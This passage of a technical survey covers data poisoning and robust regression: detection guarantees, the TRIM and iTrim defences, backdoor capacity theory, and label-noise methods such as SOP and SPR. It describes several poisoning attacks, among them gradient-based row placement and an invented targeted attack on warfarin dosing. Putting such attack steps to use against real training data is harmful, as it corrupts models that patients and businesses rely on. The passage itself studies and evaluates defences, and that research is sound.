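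Pensia and colleagues prove error bounds for a corrupted share ε below some small constant. After filtering, the error of Huber regression shrinks as rows are added until only the attacker's contribution is left. That contribution is of order σε^(3/4) if the features have bounded fourth moments, and of order σε√log(1/ε) if they are Gaussian. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, these are 0.032σ and 0.021σ. Both bounds assume that the analyst knows the covariance of the clean features, which is needed to calculate exactly how much spread the filter should allow. If the covariance is unknown, the contribution rises to order σ√ε, or 0.1σ at 1% corruption.

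The theorems guarantee a good model, but the rows that the filter removes are not necessarily the poisoned ones, because the filter ignores the responses. It would remove a row with x = 20 and y = 40 along with the poisoned row, even though that row lies exactly on the true line and would be the most informative in the dataset. It would also keep a row with ordinary features and a false response. The version with Huber regression also subtracts rows in pairs to make the noise symmetric, so a large residual would cast suspicion on both rows in the pair.

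When there is no noise, the model does give a list of corrupted rows. The error of l1 regression after filtering is at most a constant times the average absolute noise, so without noise the fit is exact. The analyst can then check the full dataset, including the rows the filter removed, and find every row that violates the true model. Peter Huber wrote, in a passage that Pensia and colleagues quote, that when sizable minority groups are present the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them". None of these theorems guarantees that the analyst can find the corrupted rows when there is noise.

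### Filtering the gradients

A row does harm only if its features and its residual together pull on the fit. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, filter on this pull directly. For least squares, the pull of a row is its gradient, the features multiplied by the residual. Sever, their algorithm, works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the remaining rows in the usual way.
2. Compute each row's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
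3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each row by its squared distance along that direction.
4. If the scores add up to more than clean data would explain, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every row at or above it, and return to step 1.

In the six-row example, a detector that removes the largest least-squares residuals would start with row 5, because the residual of the poisoned row, row 6, is −4.84, only the fourth largest in magnitude. Sever instead uses the residual multiplied by x, which is −96.7 for row 6 and 44.0 for row 5. In the first round it therefore always removes row 6, and it removes row 5 with a probability of about 21%. The refitted slope is 2 whether or not row 5 is removed.

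The main theorem guarantees a point where the average loss on clean data is nearly flat, so no small change in the weights would improve the model much. The remaining slope is of order √ε times the spread of the clean gradients, where ε is the fraction of corrupted rows, and does not grow with the number of weights. If the loss is convex, the model is therefore nearly optimal, but for a neural network the guarantee means only that training has stopped at a point where it might also have stopped on clean data. For linear regression with p features, the guarantee requires on the order of p⁵/ε² rows, or 10¹⁴ rows for 100 features and 1% corruption. Diakonikolas and colleagues do not prove that the removed rows are the poisoned ones.

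The experiments with Sever also show masking and swamping in larger datasets. In a spam filter trained on 3% poisoned emails, some of the poisoned emails had no gradient in the first round because the model already gave them their false labels. They began to stand out only after Sever had removed others. With two rounds of filtering, the worst attack left a test error of 13.5%, and a third round reduced it to 7.4% or less. In the regression experiments, most of the rival detectors did worse than no detector because they deleted mainly clean rows, which increased the proportion of poisoned rows.

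*High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to models with few nonzero weights. At each step, its algorithm makes a robust estimate of the average gradient, updates the weights, and sets all but the largest to zero. It tolerates corruption of a constant share of the rows, whereas the share that Chen and colleagues' trimming tolerates falls as k grows. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, the error in β is of order σε up to logarithmic factors. If the covariance matrix is unknown but sparse, the error is of order σ√ε. For a fixed ε, the algorithm needs on the order of k² log p rows, up to further logarithmic factors, so it can work with far fewer rows than features.

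This guarantee again applies to the model. If every nonzero weight is clearly larger than the error, the analyst can also identify the relevant features. Identifying the corrupted rows takes a further step, because Liu and colleagues' analysis uses a fresh part of the data at each iteration, so the algorithm never scores all the rows against one model. Without noise, the algorithm recovers β exactly, and the analyst can then find every row that violates the model by its nonzero residual.

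### Many subsets, one good model

Another approach looks for a large subset of rows that some linear model fits well. The clean rows form such a subset, but a mixture of clean and poisoned rows might fit even better. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) proves that, for suitable features, any linear model that fits a fraction 1 − ε of the rows well also has low loss on clean data, even if some of those rows are poisoned.

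Their theorem requires the features to be hypercontractive, meaning that in every direction the average fourth power is at most a constant times the square of the average second power. This limits how rare a feature can be. If a feature is ±1 in a share q of the rows and zero elsewhere, both averages equal q, so the constant must be at least q/q², or 1/q. If q is smaller than ε, an attacker can overwrite every row where the feature is nonzero, and no method can recover its weight. The theorem accordingly tolerates a smaller corrupted share when the constant is larger.

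Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general. Klivans and colleagues use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the search with a convex problem whose variables behave like averages over a probability distribution on solutions. This works because the proof that a well-fitting model is good uses only inequalities that also hold for these variables. The algorithm returns the average of the candidate models. Because the squared loss is convex, this model's loss is at most the average loss of the candidates.

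The resulting model's squared error on clean data exceeds the best possible by order √ε, and by almost nothing if the clean data are free of noise. The convex problem has a variable for each row that would ideally be 1 for a clean row and 0 for a corrupted one. But many subsets of rows can lead to good models, so the solution may average over several of them, and the theorem gives no guarantee about these variables. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but Liu and colleagues note that sum-of-squares algorithms are often impractical.

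### What efficient algorithms can reach

The gap between errors of order σε and σ√ε in these results comes largely from the covariance of the features. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for Gaussian features with error of order σε log(1/ε). It needs about p/ε² rows if the covariance is known. If not, the analyst can first estimate the covariance robustly, which takes about p²/ε² rows but doesn't require their responses.

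They also give evidence that on the order of p² rows are necessary. When the covariance is unknown, any statistical query algorithm that reduces the error below order √ε must either make exponentially many queries or request at least one average as precise as about p² rows would give. The bound holds even for a weaker attacker who adds rows without looking at the clean ones.

In the hard case, the clean features vary slightly less in the direction of β than in other directions, and the attacker's rows make up the difference. For any given response, the mixture of clean and attacker's rows has the same means, variances and third moments as a standard Gaussian, so these moments don't reveal the direction of β. A filter that looks for directions with too much variance finds none. Fourth moments can reveal the direction, but estimating them accurately enough takes about p² rows.

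*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies what is possible with fewer rows. Its results depend on the condition number κ, the largest variance of the features in any direction divided by the smallest. The paper analyses an existing algorithm that alternates between fitting and filtering, and shows that for Gaussian features it needs about p/ε⁴ rows, whereas the earlier analysis required at least p²/ε³. The running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset when κ and ε are constant.

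The table compares results for Gaussian features, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The last two columns are for 1,000 features, 10% corruption and σ = 1.

| Method | Covariance | Rows | Error | Rows, example | Error, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | unknown | p/ε² | σε | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | known | p/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | 100,000 | 0.23 |
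| Diakonikolas and colleagues | unknown | p²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | 100 million | 0.23 |
| Klivans and colleagues | unknown | p²/ε² | σ√ε | 100 million | 0.32 |
| Adil and colleagues | unknown | p/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | 10 million | 0.32√κ |

The guarantee in the last row holds only if εκ is below some constant. Adil and colleagues prove that, in this range, statistical query algorithms can't reduce the error below order √(εκ) without using averages that take about p² rows to estimate. This row count also includes a factor that shrinks exponentially in 1/ε, so the bound restricts these algorithms only when the number of features is very large or the corrupted share is fairly large.

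When εκ is large, their lower bound for low-degree polynomial tests suggests that an efficient algorithm needs about ε²p · min(κ², p) rows to do much better than setting every weight to zero. With 10,000 features, 10% corruption and κ = 50, that is about 250,000 rows, or 25 per feature. All of these limits concern the model's accuracy. None of the algorithms in the table has a guarantee for its list of corrupted rows when the data are noisy.

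### Backdoors that contradict nothing

The poisoned rows so far conflict with the clean ones, and the methods differ in how well they detect the conflict. A backdoor can avoid conflict altogether. Give the five clean rows a second feature, a tag that is 0 in all of them. Then add two poisoned rows in which the tag is 1: one with x = 4 and y = 2, the other with x = 5 and y = 4. The model

y = 2x − 6 · tag

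fits all seven rows exactly. Its predictions for untagged rows are perfect and every residual is zero, so an l1 method flags nothing. But the attacker can now lower any prediction by 6 by adding the tag. If the tag really did lower responses by 6, an honest dataset would look exactly the same, so no method could identify this poison from the data alone.

Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* gives a general version of this limit for binary classifiers. The attacker applies a trigger that leaves an example's true class unchanged, and gives the example the opposite label. The backdoor works if a learner that minimises training errors produces a classifier that is accurate on ordinary examples but wrong on most examples with the trigger.

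Whether this is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of inputs to which the available classifiers can assign any combination of labels, one per group, while still classifying clean data correctly. Each group must practically never occur in clean data, and for backdoors, the attacker must also be able to produce it with a permitted trigger. A successful backdoor exists exactly when the capacity is at least 1. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

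For linear classifiers with p features, the capacity is at least p − s if the clean data occupy only s dimensions. The tag in the example is one of the spare dimensions. With enough spare dimensions, even an attacker who knows nothing about the data can usually succeed by adding a random pattern to each poisoned example. But the capacity is zero if the classifier's boundary must pass through the origin and the clean data fill a convex region around the origin, because any boundary other than the correct one would misclassify some of the clean data.

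However, data that cover every possible input do not always rule out a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class changes s times over that interval. If the learner allows up to d changes, it can use two spare changes to mislabel a single point without affecting its accuracy on clean data, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so the corrupted share can be arbitrarily small. The breakdown thresholds for l1 regression don't protect against this attack because they apply only when the clean rows determine every weight.

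A learner can do better with knowledge beyond the training data. For example, if the learner knows that a wide gap separates the two classes and that triggers are too small to cross it, a classifier that preserves this gap can't also fit many poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum build a detection method on this idea. The learner has to know the set of possible triggers, but not which one the attacker used. The learner trains a classifier to minimise the robust loss, which counts an example as an error if any possible trigger would make the classifier misclassify it.

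A clean example with the trigger added looks like a poisoned example but has the opposite label, so many poisoned examples make the robust loss on the training set high. A high loss therefore shows that somebody has tampered with the training set, but not which examples are poisoned. If the loss is low and the clean dataset is large enough, the classifier resists all the possible triggers.

Manoj and Blum also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out backdoors and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent problems. If at most a third of the training set is poisoned, and an algorithm can find a subset that keeps almost all the clean examples and allows a low robust loss, the learner can obtain a robust classifier. Conversely, an algorithm that learns robustly when a share 2α of the examples is poisoned can be used to filter a training set in which a share α is poisoned,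 for α up to one sixth.

The filter in this result only has to remove enough poisoned examples for robust training on the rest to succeed. It may miss some poisoned examples and remove some clean ones. The equivalence concerns the amount of data, but it extends to computing time when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and some simple sets of triggers. Manoj and Blum suggest that the most important open problem is to find settings where both the filtering and the robust training are efficient.

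## Simulations and regression datasets with planted errors

The conditions for an exact list of the corrupted rows depend on which rows those are, so an analyst with a suspicious dataset cannot check them. Zhang and colleagues planted errors themselves so that they could check the conditions for the mean-shift Lasso, using simulated features and the features of several public datasets.

### How many errors real features allow

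The simulated datasets have standard Gaussian features, random weights and noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Each corrupted row gets an error of random sign, whose size is 10σ√(log 2n), or 29σ for 2,000 rows, plus a random amount of up to 100σ. The largest of 2,000 noise terms is usually about 3.5σ, so all of these errors are easy to see once the model is right. Zhang and colleagues took only the features from the public datasets and generated the responses in the same way as in the simulations. These tests therefore use real features, but the clean responses follow a linear model exactly, apart from the noise.

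Mutual incoherence, the condition that stops corrupted rows from pushing clean ones over the flagging threshold, reaches its limit of 1 at very different corrupted shares:

| Features | Number of features | Corrupted share at the limit | Rough calculation for Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant data | 4 | 20–25% | 24% |
| Simulated | 15 | about 15% | 17% |
| Audio features of songs | 90 | about 5% | 9% |

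The last column is calculated from the incoherence formula. If a share c of the rows is corrupted, a clean row of length ℓ may need a residual of about 0.8ℓ · c/(1 − c), in units of nλ, so the longest clean row determines how many errors the method can tolerate. With 100 rows per feature, the longest simulated row has length about 6.2. The calculation is close for the first two datasets but overestimates the tolerable number of errors in the song data by nearly a factor of two, probably because some songs have far more extreme features than a Gaussian would produce.

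The incoherence is calculated for the worst combination of error signs, so the method can still list the errors exactly above these shares if their signs are random. But the experiments corrupt rows picked at random, and an attacker who prefers rows with extreme features would reach the limit with fewer errors. Any company could run the same check on its own features before relying on the method, since a 5% limit offers little protection if competitors can hire raters.

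### Ranking 200 errors among 2,000 rows

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues corrupted 200 of 2,000 rows, each with 15 features, and varied each method's threshold for flagging rows. They compared the methods by precision, the share of flagged rows that are corrupted, and recall, the share of corrupted rows that are flagged. A method gets a perfect score if it ranks every corrupted row above every clean one.

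With the random errors described above, plain least squares and a fast version of least trimmed squares both got perfect scores, while the mean-shift Lasso and two related methods scored slightly lower. Least squares does well here because the errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so the fitted prediction for a typical row is off by only about 0.23. Few clean residuals exceed 1, while the smallest planted error is 2.9. This test therefore can't show that a robust method is needed.

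The other set of errors comes from a second model. Zhang and colleagues drew false weights β′ between −10 and 10 and gave each corrupted row the response that β′ predicts, plus the usual noise. These errors reinforce one another and pull the least-squares estimate about a tenth of the way from β to β′. By a rough calculation, about 60 of the 200 corrupted rows then have smaller residuals than the clean row with the largest residual. The mean-shift Lasso, its version with a penalty on β, and least trimmed squares performed about equally well, and least squares did somewhat worse. No method could have caught all 200 corrupted rows, because the two models' predictions differ by less than 3σ in about two of them.

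Zhang and colleagues call both error generators adversaries, but both corrupt randomly chosen rows. If an attacker instead corrupted the 200 rows where the two models disagree most, the least-squares fit would move 44% of the way to β′ instead of 10%. This attack would do more damage but be easier to trace, because those rows also have the largest errors and least squares would again rank all of them above the clean rows. The fit moves more than halfway to β′ only when the attacker controls more than about 12% of the rows, and clean rows then start to outrank corrupted ones.

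In Karmalkar and Price's one-feature experiment, the attacker chose which rows to corrupt, and l1 regression failed at 23.9% corruption. Hard thresholding failed even earlier. If the same false responses had been in randomly chosen rows, l1 regression would have failed only at about 50%, so that test would have made it look about twice as robust.

### The best penalty for prediction is the wrong one for flagging

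Zhang and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on 2,000 rows, with 15 candidate values. The error in β was competitive, but the method never achieved even subset recovery, because the list always contained clean rows. Cross-validation kept choosing very small values of λ. A small λ brings the fit close to l1 regression, which handles large errors well, but it also lowers the flagging threshold to near zero, so ordinary noise is enough to put a clean row on the list.

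Corrupted rows in the held-out data don't fully explain this, since Zhang and colleagues got much the same results when they scored the candidates on a trusted pool instead. An analyst who tunes a detector by how well it predicts, even on perfectly clean data, is tuning it for prediction rather than for finding corrupted rows.

The paper's own search, which halves λ until no unflagged residual stands out, did much better. The tests corrupted 5% to 40% of the rows in datasets of 1,000 to 30,000 rows. Over a wide range of these settings, the search returned the exact list of corrupted rows in all 20 trials, and it tolerated larger corrupted shares in larger datasets. Adding 100 trusted rows made little difference to the search, but it helped in another test with 500 rows, 90 features and a preset λ. There, the smallest error at which the list was reliably exact fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

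Zhang and colleagues also adapted two machine-learning methods that use trusted data. One learns to correct the labels and fits a model to the corrected ones. It produced the most accurate weights, especially when the trusted pool was large, but only the mean-shift Lasso was good at identifying the corrupted rows.

### When the attacker knows which labels the expert will check

The game between a bug generator and a debugger requires so much computation that Zhang and colleagues played it only on small samples from a dataset of concrete mixtures with seven features. They compared three ways of choosing which labels an expert should verify: their optimisation, the rows with the highest leverage, and a random draw. The bug generator knew which rows the first two methods would select and placed its errors accordingly. It couldn't predict the random draw, so it placed them as if there were no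 expert.

The optimised choice of points to check clearly beat both checking high-leverage points and checking none. Random checking sometimes worked because the attacker could not anticipate it, but it did worse overall.

The result also held with noise of standard deviation 0.1, a case the theory does not cover. But the attacker in the noisy game used the attack designed for noiseless data or, where no such attack existed, added 1 to some randomly chosen responses, which is ten times the noise's standard deviation. No experiment tested an attacker who spreads many errors of three standard deviations each.

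### Poisoned medical, loan and house-price data

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested regression against attackers who choose both the features and the response of each poisoned row. They used three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They scaled every feature and response to between 0 and 1 and required the poisoned rows to stay in that range.

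Their strongest attack starts from copies of real rows with the responses flipped to the other end of the range. It then adjusts one poisoned row at a time:

1. Fit the model to the clean and poisoned rows together.
2. Calculate how a small change in the row's features, and in most versions its response, would change the fitted weights, and through them the error on clean data.
3. Move the row in the direction that increases this error most, keep it within the allowed range, and refit.

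The attack repeats these steps until the error stops growing. At its most effective, it multiplied the mean squared error by 155.7. With 20% poison in the warfarin data, it changed a Lasso model's predicted dose by a median of 139%. A simpler attack draws rows from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to the wrong extreme. It ran in a fraction of a second and usually did somewhat less harm.

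In the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by about 60, and switching to Huber regression, which gives the same β as the mean-shift Lasso, multiplied it by another 3.28. This dataset may be particularly hard, since the models had to learn 275 weights from about 467 rows, but the theory also predicts this failure when the attacker chooses the features. Chen and colleagues' trimmed method did even worse, despite its guarantee against corrupted rows, with errors up to 63,087 times those of the undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that features are uncorrelated.

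### The trimmed-loss defence

Jagielski and colleagues propose TRIM, a defence that searches for the n rows that a model fits best, where n is the number of clean rows. It fits a model to n random rows, selects the n rows from the whole dataset with the smallest residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The target is the least trimmed squares solution, with an optional penalty on the weights. In every case they tried, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained without poison.

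For plain least squares, their guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the attacker adds αn rows to n clean ones. The clean rows are one possible choice of n rows, so the best choice has a total squared error no larger than theirs. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen rows are clean, so the average squared error on these is at most 1/(1 − α) times that of the clean model, or 1.25 times for α = 20%. The bound does not cover the clean rows left out, and there can be up to αn of them.

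The bound also applies only to the best set of rows, which TRIM need not find. Take the five clean rows with x from 1 to 5 and the poisoned row with x = 20 and y = 0. If TRIM leaves out the poisoned row first, the other five fit perfectly and it stops. If it leaves out any other row first, the poisoned row pulls the slope below 0.24, row 5 has the largest residual, and TRIM discards row 5 permanently. TRIM therefore succeeds from only one of the six possible starts. Several restarts would solve the problem here, and the experiments limit the features too tightly to allow a row this extreme.

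The tests favour TRIM because Jagielski and colleagues gave it the true number of poisoned rows and optimised the attacks against models without TRIM. They measured success by prediction error. They write that TRIM isolates most of the poisoned points, but they don't report how many of the discarded rows were poisoned.

*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, does report how many poisoned rows its method identified. The paper, later published as *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, assumes that the clean features vary in only a few directions. The method first finds those directions by trimming the rows that fit them worst, then runs a trimmed regression. In simulations with 400 rows, 10 to 150 of them poisoned, the first step identified every poisoned row, provided the analyst allowed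 for enough directions and did not overestimate the number of clean rows. A rival method failed with as few as 20 poisoned rows.

That is perfect recall, but precision may be low. The analyst in these tests kept between 210 and 250 rows. If 20 of the 400 rows are poisoned and the analyst keeps 250, at least 130 of the 150 discarded rows are clean. Without noise, the analyst could restore these clean rows by checking every row against the recovered directions. Liu and colleagues describe their data as much more adversarial than the data in earlier tests, but they drew the poisoned features at random, from a space that shares half its directions with the space of clean features. An attacker who stayed within the clean directions would get past the first step.

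### TRIM without the number of poisoned rows

An analyst doesn't normally know how many rows are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) found that TRIM depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of this number. Poison stays in the data if the estimate is too low, but if it is too high, TRIM removes useful clean rows and the error rises again. If 4% of the rows are poisoned and the estimate is 14%, more than two thirds of the rows TRIM removes must be clean.

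Their improved version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of estimates of how much of the data is poisoned and tracks the training loss. In their example, the loss falls steeply until the last poisoned rows are removed and then levels off, and iTrim stops at that point. On 26 datasets, it consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed estimate of 14%.

The bend is so sharp because the attack makes large errors. It takes real rows from a similar dataset and moves each response to the far end of the allowed range, choosing the rows where this makes the largest change. Smaller errors would blur the bend. In the earlier example of 100 rows among 10,000 with shifts of 3σ, the poison adds 9% to the mean squared error around the true line, and about 8% once the fitted line has tilted towards the shifted rows. In a clean dataset, removing the worst 1% of the rows lowers the loss by about as much.

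This attack leaves the features alone, and Huber regression withstands it. The table gives the mean absolute error on the warfarin data, where 2% of poison is roughly what an average contributor to the dataset could have supplied:

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, after iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
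| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |

Huber regression without filtering does as well here as the other models do with iTrim, but it failed on the house prices. This difference fits the theorems, which guarantee robustness of l1-type losses to false responses but not to false features, although the amounts of poison also differed.

Müller and colleagues also show that the damage depends on the model. The attack that rounds features to 0 or 1 barely affects a neural network, whose error rose from 0.051 to 0.055 with 10% poison. Real rows seldom lie in the corners of the feature space, where this attack puts its points, so a flexible model can fit the poison there and the clean data everywhere else. The model then has low error on clean data but makes false predictions in the corners, much like a model with a backdoor.

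In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe an attack that places each poisoned row to increase the combined loss on the clean rows and the earlier poisoned rows. They report that it causes larger errors than Jagielski and colleagues' attack with the same number of poisoned rows. They also argue that TRIM could take exponentially many steps in the worst case, though Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen.

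Wen and colleagues propose an alternative that draws many random groups of rows and relies on at least one being free of poison. When 20% of the rows are poisoned, about one in nine groups of 10 rows is clean. If a group needs as many rows as there are weights, this can't work for the house-price data, which has 275 features, because the chance that a group is clean is about 2 in 10²⁷.

### A targeted attack that average error would miss

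Jagielski and colleagues studied only attacks that aim to make predictions worse in general, and left attacks on particular predictions to future work. TRIM's guarantee does not rule out these targeted attacks, because it holds even if TRIM discards some clean rows.

Suppose a warfarin dataset has 1,000 clean rows, and 10 of the patients take a rare drug that has its own feature. An attacker adds 20 rows for invented patients who take this drug and otherwise look ordinary, each with a dose exactly 5σ above what the true model predicts. TRIM is set to discard 20 rows, the correct number of poisoned rows. A model with the wrong weight for the drug fits all the invented patients perfectly, so the lowest loss comes from keeping them and discarding the 10 real patients who take the drug, along with the 10 noisiest of the others. TRIM will typically reach this solution from a random start, since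 the invented patients outnumber the real patients who take the drug two to one.

The list then contains only clean rows. The mean squared error over all patients rises by only about a quarter, but the predicted dose for anyone taking the drug is wrong by 5σ. L1 regression fails in the same way because the poisoned rows, though only 2% of the data, hold most of the weight in this one direction.

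## Experiments on neural networks trained with wrong labels

An l1 method finds a wrong label by the large residual it leaves, so it needs a model that can't fit every label. But large neural networks can reach zero training error even on completely random labels, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Every residual is then zero, so the method finds no wrong labels even if someone has tampered with the data.

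### Why an l1 loss is not enough

The same thing happens in linear regression with as many independent features as rows. The matrix P, which turns responses into least-squares residuals, is then zero, so errors in the responses don't affect the residuals.

Switching to the l1 loss doesn't help, because a network that matches every label, including the wrong ones, also minimises that loss, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*. Giving each row a shift variable with an l1 penalty doesn't help either, because the network can match all the labels while every shift stays at zero.

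*Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (Talak, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem by Ghosh and co-authors that seems to contradict this. It shows that with ten classes, the same model minimises a form of l1 loss with or without wrong labels, as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. But the theorem assumes a particular distribution of errors and concerns the average loss over that distribution. In a finite training set, the network can memorise each image with its label.

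Detection is still possible because networks tend to learn the correct labels first. Most methods for selecting clean examples depend on this, as *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains. The selection therefore has to start after the network has learned the correct labels but before it has memorised the wrong ones.

### Sparse over-parameterization

Liu and colleagues add a shift to each of the network's outputs so that the shifts can absorb the wrong labels before the network memorises them. Their method, sparse over-parameterization (SOP), has no explicit penalty. It writes each shift as s = u·u − v·v and trains u and v along with the network:

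1. Start every u and v extremely close to zero, at around 10⁻⁸.
2. Compare each label with the network's output plus the shift.
3. Adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
4. Adjust u and v in the same way, with a learning rate ρ times the network's, and return to step 2.

The squares make small shifts grow very slowly. The gradient for u is proportional to u itself, so u grows by a percentage at each step. In the linear version with squared loss and very small steps, u equals

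u₀ · exp(2ρν)

where u₀ is the starting value and ν is the row's residual (label minus fitted value) added up over training. The formula for v has a minus sign in the exponent. With u₀ = 10⁻⁸ and ρ = 10, a row with ν = 0.46 has a shift of only about 10⁻⁸, while a row with ν = 0.92 has a shift of about 1. A row therefore gets a noticeable shift only if its residual persists long enough for ν to approach a threshold, which here is 0.92. If the network learns a correct label quickly, the residual disappears before that.

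The threshold acts as an l1 penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that for linear models, as u₀ approaches zero and ρ grows to match, gradient descent leads to the solution of

minimise over β and s:  ½‖β‖² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|  subject to y = Xβ + s

with λ = log(1/u₀)/(2ρ), provided that it converges. In the five-row example with an error of 10 in row 3, this gives the exact slope and a single shift of 10 for any λ above 2/15. If λ is smaller, because the shifts learn too fast, the slope is too low and every row gets a shift.

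They also prove exact recovery of β and all the errors when λ is large enough and

k²r < n/(4μ)

where k is the number of wrong labels, n the number of rows, r the rank of X, and μ the largest leverage divided by the average leverage. This is a cautious version of the half-the-weight condition for l1 regression. For any direction h, no single |xᵢᵀh| can exceed √(μr/n) times the sum of all of them, so k rows hold at most k√(μr/n) of the weight. That is below one half exactly when the inequality holds.

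The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who picks the labels after seeing the features, but only if very few labels are wrong. With 50,000 rows, rank 10 and equal leverage, k can be at most 35, or 0.07% of the data. The low-rank assumption also removes the original difficulty, since, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their linear model can't overfit wrong labels the way a deep network can. The theorem explains why the shifts stay sparse, but not why the method works on a real network with 40% wrong labels.

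### Accuracy on mislabelled images

Liu and colleagues tested SOP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes and 50,000 small training images each. In SOP, each image has one shift per class. If a picture of a cat carries the label "dog", its shifts should be +1 for dog and −1 for cat. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training with random wrong labels.

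| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, SOP | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.3% | 93.2% | 51.4% | 74.7% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 90.1% | 45.2% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 76.2% | 86.8% | 36.3% | 60.3% |
| 80% | 59.3% | 68.3% | 20.2% | 30.2% |

An extended version, SOP+, also encourages the network to make the same prediction for altered copies of an image and to use all the classes in its predictions. With 80% wrong labels, it reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.3% on CIFAR-100, so much of the robustness at high error rates comes from something other than the shifts.

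Results were similar when the wrong labels came from human mistakes. Workers had relabelled CIFAR-10 three times, and on the least favourable combination of their labels, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy and SOP+ reached 93.2%. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, ordinary training reached 55.5% and SOP+ reached 67.8%. The SOP+ runs used a different network from the ordinary runs, which may account for some of the gain.

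In another test, the errors followed fixed pairs of classes, such as trucks labelled as cars, but the images were still picked at random, and no attacker chose any of the labels. For these errors, Liu and colleagues set the learning rate of v ten times higher than for random ones, so the analyst had to know something about the errors in advance.

All these results measure the model's accuracy, and the study doesn't report how many of the large shifts belonged to wrong labels. The trained network agreed with about 80% of the training labels when 20% were flipped, and with about 60% when 40% were flipped. This is some indirect evidence, since the network left roughly the right number of labels unfitted, though they may not have been the flipped ones.

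### Regression on the network's features

Another approach keeps the linear model and applies it to features from the network. Wang, Sun and Fu (2022), in *Scalable Penalized Regression for Noise Detection in Learning with Noisy Labels*, use the numbers that the network computes just before its final, linear layer. Their method, SPR, repeats this cycle:

1. Compute the features of every training image and reduce them to a few dimensions.
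2. Run the mean-shift regression of the labels on these features, lowering λ from a very high value towards zero.
3. Rank the images by how early their shifts become nonzero, and flag the first half.
4. Train the network for another pass through the data, treating the unflagged images as clean, and return to step 1.

SPR divides the data into pieces, each with ten images from each of ten classes, which cuts the time per pass from about six hours to 54 seconds.

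The theorem for SPR has the same three conditions as Zhang and colleagues' theorem for the mean-shift Lasso, and good features make the incoherence condition much easier to meet. Suppose the network maps all cats to one point, all dogs to another, and so on, with these points in perpendicular directions. The incoherence is then the ratio of wrong to correct labels in the worst class, so it stays below 1 as long as most images in every class have the right label. By comparison, the rough calculation used for the regression datasets gives a limit of only about 20% errors for 100 rows with ten Gaussian features.

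Wang and colleagues measured how many of the images that SPR kept had correct labels. With 40% random errors in CIFAR-10, 93.9% did. SPR always flags half the data, so the flagged half must have contained about 92% of the wrong labels, and about 74% of the flagged images were mislabelled. With 80% random errors, the flagged half contained about 56% of the wrong labels, only slightly more than the 50% that a random half would contain.

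Flagging half the data is reasonable when the aim is to train a better network, but it is too imprecise for identifying a few poisoned examples. If 500 of 50,000 images have poisoned labels, flagging 25,000 images gives a precision of at most 2%.

Test accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the list of flagged images. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, ordinary training reached 65.5% accuracy, and leaving out the flagged images raised this to 80.4%. CutMix, which pastes parts of images together and mixes their labels, reached 87.0% without flagging any images.

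### Knockoffs and decoy labels

An analyst doesn't know how many labels are wrong, so *Knockoffs-SPR* (Wang, Fu and Sun, 2023) uses the data to determine how many images to keep. The method aims to hold the expected share of wrong labels among the kept images below a chosen level q. This target doesn't limit the share of flags that are false. A method that kept 100 correctly labeled images and flagged the other 49,900 would meet it, even if nearly all of those flags were false.

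The method gives each image a decoy label, called a knockoff, and compares it with the actual one:

1. Split the images in half and estimate β on one half.
2. For each image in the other half, calculate how badly its actual label fits, and how badly the decoy fits. (With β fixed, the λ at which a shift appears is simply the size of the residual.)
3. Score the image by the misfit of its actual label. Make the score negative if the actual label fits better than the decoy, and positive if it fits worse.
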